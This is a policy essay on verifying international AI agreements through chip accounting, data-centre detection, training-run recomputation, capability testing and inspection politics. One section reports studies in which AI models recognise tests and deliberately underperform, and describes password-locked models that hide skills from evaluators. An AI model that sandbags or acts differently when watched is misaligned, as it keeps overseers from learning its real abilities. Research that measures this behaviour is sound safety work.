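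Nuclear accounting has not always been that precise. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its Tokai reprocessing plant could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium after 25 years of operation. That was about 3 percent of what the plant had separated, and enough for some 25 bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb, although Japan later explained most of the gap. Plutonium is hard to track because some of it sticks to pipes and ends up in waste. Chips are easier to account for, since they can be counted one by one and can carry serial numbers.

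People do divert chips. Epoch AI reports that American prosecutors have accused Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. At $30,000 each, that would be about 83,000 chips. Bloomberg's reporting also suggests that Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner blacklisted by Washington, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. A register and inspections should reveal such gaps.

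### Locating large data centres

Satellites can find large data centres without the other country's permission, just as they found missile silos. Analysts look mainly at the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large chillers out of proportion to the building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

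The researcher Joshua Clymer tested this with a program that classifies satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. By that limit, satellites could find the 200 MW run in the example, which is 20 times the minimum size, but the 4 MW run is too small. A 10 MW site could perform at most about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a 100-day run.

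Electricity records help narrow the search, if power companies share them. Data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, while most offices and shops do not. But aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has counted 137 large cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

Satellite images can also help check what companies say about known sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with images for a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It found enough inconsistencies to conclude that nobody should rely on official timelines and permits alone. But the images don't show what the computers inside are doing, just as Cold War satellites couldn't show the warheads inside a silo. Shavit points out that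 the same hardware can be used to train a model for public benefit or for crime.

### Confirming what the chips are doing

A data centre that openly serves customers could also be training a forbidden model. Inspectors could look for signs of this in the power supply, in the network traffic or on the chips.

Power readings may reveal training because chips that train a model together work in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. When chips serve a model to customers, their power use depends more on demand. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an experiment with one Nvidia H200 chip. The researcher recorded the current it drew while it trained models, served them and ran unrelated programs, and hid some of the training inside work declared as serving. An experiment on one chip does not show whether power readings would reveal training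 in a data centre with 145,000 chips, where the owner may be adding false signals on purpose.

Inspectors could also use power readings to estimate the chips' total work and compare it with what the company declared. But a company could get around this check by understating how efficient its software is. Suppose it declares that 145,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, took 100 days to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If its software actually lets each chip perform 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the declared run takes only 80 days. The company can use the other 20 days for a secret run of about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, and the chips look equally busy throughout. To detect this, inspectors would need to know how fast the declared run should have been, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

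Checking network traffic avoids some of this guesswork. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the time and a hash of all data entering or leaving the data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Someone who has only the code cannot work out the data, but changing the data changes the code. If inspectors later asked, the company would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes. Data for a secret job would leave hashes that matched none of the declared work. The building would still need guards and cameras, because someone could carry a finished model out on a drive.

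Such devices are at an early stage. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on a 2026 workshop, describes growing interest in small demonstrations using off-the-shelf parts, but the participants were still deciding their plans.

Chips could also record the computations they run. Baker and colleagues think this would give inspectors the most complete information, because a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data had produced a model. Some AI chips already have a version of the necessary security features. Britain's AI Security Institute used these features in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

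Those three organisations trusted each other much more than Washington and Beijing do. The features may also fail against a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules, and Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. China would also have to trust Nvidia's chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building.

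If the logs were trustworthy, inspectors would not need to read all of them. Under Shavit's design, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. Suppose a company with 145,000 chips uses 2,900 of them, or 2 percent, for a secret run of 10²⁵ operations. The chance that an inspector who examines *n* chips at random finds at least one of the 2,900 is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance of detecting the secret run reaches 95 percent when inspectors check 149 chips, which an inspection team could manage. Satellites would miss the same run if the company did it at a separate site. The 95 percent figure assumes that each chip in the run saved a snapshot and that the company could not alter it.

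### Recomputing samples of a training run

Inspectors can't tell from the numbers alone which training run produced a snapshot of a model's weights. Shavit would therefore require the company to keep a transcript of every large run, containing the training data in the order used, the settings, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The company would have to produce the matching transcript for each snapshot found on a chip, and a snapshot without one would be evidence of a secret run.

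The company could invent a transcript, for instance to make a forbidden run look like a permitted one. To check, inspectors pick some intervals at random. For each, they load the weights saved at the start, repeat the training with the stated data and settings, and compare the result with the weights saved at the end. If the company faked a tenth of the intervals, inspectors who check 29 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake.

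Checking takes far less computation than training. If the company divided the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations into 10,000 intervals, rerunning 29 of them would take about 1.45 × 10²⁴ operations. A facility with 10,000 chips could do that in about four days. For a model with two trillion weights, each saved copy takes up 4 terabytes, so the company would have to store at least 40 petabytes, which is a lot but manageable for a company with such a data centre.

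Random checks are less likely to catch a company that faked only a few intervals. It might, for example, secretly train a forbidden model and insert the result at one point in an otherwise honest transcript. Inspectors could guard against this by also rechecking the intervals in which the weights changed most. Because of rounding, the same calculation gives slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to allow a margin of error, which a cheat may be able to exploit. Baker and colleagues say more research is still needed on how to detect data and code designed to fool these checks.

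Recomputation can establish how much compute went into a declared model and what data the company used. But inspectors need the company's data, code and weights to do it, and these are its most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the work in a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard together. The company would first hand over only hashes of these files. Later it would load the files themselves into the data centre, where software would confirm that they matched the hashes, run the checks and report little more than whether the company had complied. This design would limit the risk of spying but not remove it.

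### Looking for undeclared sites

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government pursued a bomb at others. Baker found that the inspection system then in use repeatedly missed secret facilities. Governments later gave the IAEA more power to visit suspicious sites. Baker knows of no major failure under the strongest version of nuclear inspections, but few countries are known to have tried to cheat under it, so its record is limited evidence that it works.

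Inspectors have often needed a tip to find a secret site. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French intelligence exposed another at Fordow in 2009. Baker and colleagues propose using the same kinds of sources for AI. Spies and hackers would look for undeclared data centres, inspectors would interview engineers, and employees who reported a violation would receive protection and perhaps a reward. None of this requires new technology, and intelligence agencies can start without an agreement.

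Whether anyone reveals a secret project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each has a 1 percent chance of informing in a given year, a project with 200 people has an 87 percent chance of being exposed that year, and one with 20 people has an 18 percent chance. The real chance would probably be lower in China, where an informer would risk a long prison sentence. An American who told Chinese inspectors about a government project would also be in serious trouble.

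Several imperfect methods may be enough together. Three independent methods that each had a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden site would together have a chance of

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 percent

In the restraint game from the section on AI arms control, that is just enough to deter a government that values racing alone at 10. But the methods are only partly independent. For example, a small underground site is harder to see from space and needs fewer staff who might talk.

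Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also point out that if countries track every new chip, inspectors only need to search for hidden ones when the agreement begins. That is a reason to start a register early, because each year without one adds to the chips that inspectors would later have to find.

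### Why compute limits wear out

The IAEA tries to make sure that no country can divert 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, without being noticed. That amount has hardly needed to change because the physics hasn't. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a factor of three a year, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵, the most that fits in a 10 MW site for 100 days, after

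ln 20 / ln 3 ≈ 2.7 years

If chips also did 40 percent more work per unit of electricity each year, it would take about two years. AMC Insights (2026) makes a similar comparison with chemical weapons, for which the 1997 inspection rules still largely work. AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, so governments would have to keep revising the rules for AI.

Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't keep a particular capability out of everyone's hands forever. But it can let governments monitor the newest models, which still require the most compute, and give them time to prepare defences before others can train similar models in secret. If the largest training runs keep growing, they will remain easy to find. Governments that wanted more time could restrict chip production or research into better algorithms, but both would be costly.

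Companies can also spread a training run over many sites. The 200 MW run could be split across 25 sites of 8 MW, each too small for satellites to find reliably. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² operations, some 8,000 times fewer than the large run in the example, so it does not prove that a frontier run could work this way. Harack and colleagues nevertheless assume that distributed training on that scale will become practical, and design their system to cover small data centres. Spreading out the chips makes them harder to see, but the company still has to obtain 145,000 of them, so an accurate register would still work.

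Developers now use much more compute after the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and software adjusts its weights to favour what worked. Much of the compute goes into producing these attempts, and from outside this looks similar to answering customers. Developers also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies. A cap on training alone therefore misses a growing part of what makes a system capable. The MIRI draft's separate cap on further training, set at 10²³ operations, would be hard to check because 29 chips could reach it in 100 days using only 40 kilowatts. Baker and colleagues would count large-scale use as well as training, which covers more of the problem but requires companies to disclose more about their business.

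Any system based on the records of TSMC and its suppliers would have difficulty tracking Chinese chips, because Huawei's chips increasingly come from Chinese factories whose records Washington does not have. For now Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could now build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex. Inspectors would therefore have a short list of Chinese factories to visit, but Beijing would have to let them in. China would have a similar worry about American AI chips, because most are made in Taiwan and the records belong to companies in the United States or its partners.

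Gaming chips are another gap. Harack and colleagues note that the best ones are nearly as powerful as specialised AI chips, and that millions of people own them. An agreement would have to include these chips, limit what manufacturers let them do, or accept that it will not cover some training.

### How long it would take and what it would cost

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They thought that with concentrated effort, engineers could design and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and make enough to replace older ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by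 Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, also gives rough development times for different methods and calls AI verification research "nascent".

There has been some progress since then, but not the serious effort the five-year estimate assumes. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that CAISI and industry set up a consortium to build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre, and that American research agencies fund the work. In November 2026 Chinese and Western researchers argued in a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), that verification could expand the range of AI risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

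The cost of verification depends mainly on whether existing chips have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate would cost about $600 billion. Adding a sensor to each of them instead would cost about $2 billion if each sensor cost $100 including installation, which is only a guess. A neutral data centre with 10,000 chips would cost $300 million for the chips, plus the building and its security. Inspections would be a small part of the total. Baker roughly estimates that they would cost about as much as inspections under the nuclear nonproliferation treaties, or less.

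The system could miss violations however much governments spent on it, so they would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check for secret underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks observes that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The governments could not agree, so they left underground tests out of that year's test ban treaty.

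Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The Soviet Union and the United States, for instance, first admitted inspectors to check medium-range missiles and only later long-range ones. For AI, the easiest first step would be for the United States and China to declare their data centres above 10 MW, since each could check the other's list with satellites it already has.

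## What is hard to verify: capabilities, military use and the cost of inspection

Inspectors can estimate how much computing a company does by counting its chips, but they can't use that count to determine what the company's models can do, whether an officer approved an air strike, or whether an army is using a model built for office work. Checking promises about these things requires other evidence, and better evidence usually reveals more secrets.

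### Testing for a dangerous skill

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do. To find out whether a model can hack, for example, testers put it in a simulated network, give it a hacker's tools and record how far it gets. Breaking in shows that the model can hack, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because it might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or some further training.

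The model may also have been unlucky. Suppose it fails 100 times in a row. A model that succeeds in 3 percent of attempts would do that with a probability of

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is below about 3 percent. At a rate of 3 percent, a criminal who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about 30 times. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 failures in a row. At the $46 per attempt that AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, that would cost $138,000, which a government can easily afford. But the result would apply only to the instructions and tools that the testers used.

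The closest equivalent to a nuclear inspector's physical measurements would be looking inside an AI model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate a model's internal workings into concepts that people understand, and might one day show that a model lacks a skill. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, interpretability methods can't yet produce conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept.

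### Models that recognise a test

Evaluations are even less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested. In a 2025 study, Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use, and asked them which came from tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

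Some AI models have cheated on tests they recognised, though recognising a test doesn't always lead to cheating. In 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet some multiplication problems. The model got 99 percent right when it had reason to do well, but 34 percent when it had read that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13 percent of transcripts from one set of automated checks. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this suspicion, the model sometimes behaved worse. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones are unlikely to be worse at spotting tests.

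Apollo's model deceived its testers without anyone training it to. A government that wanted to break an agreement could deliberately train a model to hide a skill from anyone who didn't know a password. Greenblatt and colleagues built models like this in 2024 to test whether the hidden skill could be recovered, and found that training the model on a few good examples of the skill was often enough. But the testers had to know which skill to look for and be able to retrain the model, which usually requires its weights, and an American company would not give those to Chinese inspectors.

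Anyone can retrain a released model, and a limit on publishing weights avoids this problem. To verify a promise that no unreleased model has a given skill, inspectors would have to find every such model and test it again after each round of training.

### Did a person approve the strike?

The Lima commitment on nuclear weapons and the broader one that Bessent reported from Shenzhen are both hard to verify, because a missile does the same damage whether an officer or a program chose the target. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind. An observer may be able to see its sensors but not its algorithm. Even if inspectors examined the software, the army could install a different version after they left, much faster than it could build another missile.

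The Soviet Union showed how well a government can hide automation. In 1985 it began operating Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering nuclear retaliation if its leaders had been killed. The public learned of it only in 1993. By most accounts a few officers in a bunker still made the final decision, so Perimeter might have complied with the Lima commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

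The Shenzhen commitment is also too vague to check. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even a rule that a person must approve each strike might mean little. If a program proposes 200 targets in an hour and one officer approves them all, the officer has 18 seconds for each. Sky News Arabia (2026) explains that approval can become a formality if the officer lacks the time or independent information to question the program. For real control, the officer would need to understand why the program chose a target and be able to refuse it or call off the attack.

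Rivals could still offer each other indirect evidence, starting by publishing their doctrine, the rules their own forces follow. A 2023 Pentagon directive required autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018, China told a UN meeting that it was concerned about autonomous weapons with several characteristics, including that nobody can switch them off once they have started. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside that description even if it chose its own targets. Comparing such texts would at least show whether the two governments mean the same thing by human control.

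The United States and China could also watch each other's military exercises. Under the 1986 Stockholm Document, countries in NATO and the Warsaw Pact gave 42 days' notice of large exercises and invited observers to the largest. Observers of an AI exercise could see whether officers catch false targets planted by the organisers, though an army can behave differently in battle than it does in front of observers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that there are still no concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or escalate a war, and joint tabletop exercises could help produce some.

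In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies record what the operator saw and did in each attack, and give an international body a hash of the record. If someone later disputed an attack, the army would open the record, and the hash would show whether it had been altered. But the hash can't show that the record was accurate when it was made, since a program could have entered the approvals itself. Opening the record would also reveal how the army fights.

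Lamberth and Scharre suggest making software harder to change by putting the permitted code in read-only memory, or fitting weapons with devices that report any update. They warn that a routine update on the eve of a conflict could then look like a violation and make the crisis worse. Governments could instead ban something visible. If they fear swarms of small armed drones that choose their own targets, they could ban all small armed drones, including those that people steer.

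The two commitments also differ in how much a government would gain by cheating. Neither government has an obvious reason to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war, since a mistake could destroy its own country, so the Lima commitment may hold without checks. Speed matters more in a conventional battle, and Liao says China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. An army that waits for a person to approve each step could lose to one that doesn't, so the Shenzhen commitment is more tempting to break and nearly as hard to check.

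### Why inspections are hard to agree on

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a general explanation for why rivals so rarely accept inspections that would reassure both of them. The inspectors would also learn things that are useful in a war. Arms races are expensive and often leave both sides about where they began, so both should benefit from a deal to avoid one. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why they fail to reach a deal, because a government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere.

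Their mathematical model has one country that could arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first country keeps the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the cheat can lose if the deal collapses, *G* is its gain from success, and *k* is the cost of the programme. If λ is 10 percent, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 5, so the chance of detection must be at least 44 percent.

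If satellites and spies give the watching country only a 20 percent chance of detecting cheating, it needs inspectors. But inspections also have to be safe for the country that admits them. Suppose that inspectors with enough access to raise the chance of detection to 30 percent would also learn enough to make an attack worthwhile. Since a 30 percent chance is still too low to deter cheating, no level of inspection would both deter cheating and keep the inspected country safe.

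Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three sets of negotiations. After the 1991 Gulf War, the office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors couldn't investigate the programmes without learning about his security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as proof that he had something to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would reveal what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time, then realised it couldn't accept the same inspections at home.

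The INF Treaty succeeded after the negotiators found a way for inspections to reveal less. Inspectors got regular access to only one missile factory, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without exposing the details of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using better sensors that work from outside and a neutral inspector that neither side can infiltrate.

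They add that agreements are harder when one society is more closed than the other. During the Cold War, the United States thought Moscow already learned a great deal from American openness, so it wanted inspections and Moscow resisted them. The same could happen with China, since American AI companies face more scrutiny from journalists, courts and legislators than Chinese ones. As in the Iraqi case, a refusal to admit inspectors could be hard to interpret. If Beijing kept them out of a data centre, it might be hiding a forbidden model or just protecting its secrets.

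### A missile silo and a data centre

In 2023 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended this argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They asked how easily outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armies and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to get closer if the two versions look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, they learn about much more than the weapon in question. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because some changed over time.

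| | Few uses | Used throughout armies and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships, tanks and combat aircraft: limits, with few or restricted inspections |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites: almost no agreements |

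Vaynman and Volpe group military AI with cyber weapons and satellites. An AI system's military features are mostly in its software, so inspectors would need to see how the system works. Because AI has so many uses, governments would worry about what else the inspectors might learn.

In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on Meta's open-weight Llama model, although Meta's licence forbade military use. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. To verify a promise that armies won't use civilian models, inspectors would have to search military networks, which both governments would be very reluctant to allow.

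A missile silo is much easier to inspect than a data centre. The rival already knows the silo's location from satellites, and an inspector who counts the covered warheads on a missile doesn't learn how to build a warhead. A data centre may hold model weights, and a spy who copied them would have the model itself. The same building might also serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces. An inspector who learned how its power and cooling worked would know how to disable it, which matters more if each side is threatening to sabotage the other's projects.

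But the risk depends on what inspectors want to know. They can count chips without access to the weights, but they may need to retrain a model to test it thoroughly. Governments could also limit military and civilian computing alike, as the MIRI draft treaty does, so that inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers had a similar option between the world wars, which was to ban all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have made violations easier to spot, but nobody wanted to give up civilian vehicles.

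A technology can also become easier to control. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, but they reached a similar agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, but by 1971 space rockets had grown larger and the missiles were in silos. Vaynman and Volpe's explanation is less encouraging for AI, because armies and businesses are adopting the same models.

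### Proof without the weights

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, might let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. They allow one party to convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company would first publish a code that commits it to one set of weights. It could then answer the inspectors' test questions and attach a proof that each answer came from those weights. If the company later changed the model, its proofs would no longer match the code.

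The method works but is slow. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which proving a single use of a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip. Running a model that size normally takes around a second or less. At that speed, proofs for 10,000 test questions would take one chip 93 days, or 100 chips less than a day. If the time grows in line with the model's size, one proof for a model with 400 billion weights would take almost seven hours. That might be acceptable for occasional spot checks, but not for checking everything a data centre does.

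Chip security features or a neutral data centre could do a similar job much faster, if both governments trusted them. All these methods can show that a particular model gave a particular answer, but not that the answer reflects the model's full ability, that the inspectors asked the right questions, or that the company has no other model.

Nuclear experts have faced a similar problem for decades, because an inspector who measures a warhead closely enough to confirm it is real might learn its design. In 2014 physicists proposed a way to compare a warhead with a genuine one without recording the details of either. Researchers tested the idea on simple metal objects in 2016, but no treaty has used it. Methods for AI might develop faster because software is cheaper to test than warheads, but the nuclear experience is a reason not to rely on them yet.

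### Agreements without inspectors

Governments have made useful agreements with hardly any inspection. The Incidents at Sea agreement worked because a captain can see when another ship comes too close. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, and the Americans knew at once who had done it. Neither side could gain much by cheating in secret, and the two navies met regularly to go through complaints. Lamberth and Scharre cite the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as further examples, since they require members to be open about destroying their stocks but involve no formal inspections.

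The 1972 ban on biological weapons, by contrast, is hard to verify. A laboratory can break it without any outsider noticing, and the Soviet Union did so on a huge scale. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in public the following year, but complaints under the treaty go to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's role only in 1992.

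The United States stayed in the treaty even after voicing its suspicions. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington tends to stick to broken agreements to protect the arms control process. The United States also gave up little by staying, since President Nixon had already unilaterally renounced American biological weapons in 1969. It would lose far more if it stopped training frontier models while China continued in secret.

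Vaynman and Volpe conclude from cases like these that when a technology is hard to inspect, governments may do better to regulate how they use it than what they own. Lamberth and Scharre suggest an agreement of this kind for uncrewed ships, an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 naval rules. Each navy could watch how the other's uncrewed ships behaved, whatever software they ran. But a government would learn of a violation only after it happened, and a software update could change a ship's behaviour overnight.

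### How much checking each promise needs

The table lists the main proposals roughly in order of how much verification they need, from least to most. The order depends on how easily the other side would notice a violation and how much the violator could gain before then.

| Promise | How the other side could check | Verification needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a hotline and attend talks | It notices when nobody answers | None |
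| Share methods for testing models | It sees what it receives | None |
| Keep autonomous ships at a safe distance | Its own sensors | Little |
| Leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people | Almost no way to check | Little, while neither side wants to automate it |
| Don't publish weights above an agreed level of danger | Download and test the model | Little, but only after release |
| Report serious AI incidents | Victims' records and press reports | Moderate |
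| Involve a person in every major military operation | Doctrine, exercises and decision logs | High; the evidence is partial |
| Have no unreleased model with a dangerous skill | Repeated tests with access to the weights | Very high; no reliable method exists |
| Keep civilian models out of military use | Searches of military networks | Very high; probably unacceptable to both |

Incident reporting needs more checking than the hotline that carries the reports. If a Chinese AI agent breaks into an American network and Beijing doesn't report it, the Americans won't know that a warning was due unless they find the breach themselves. They may not find it, just as Australia didn't find the Medicare breach.
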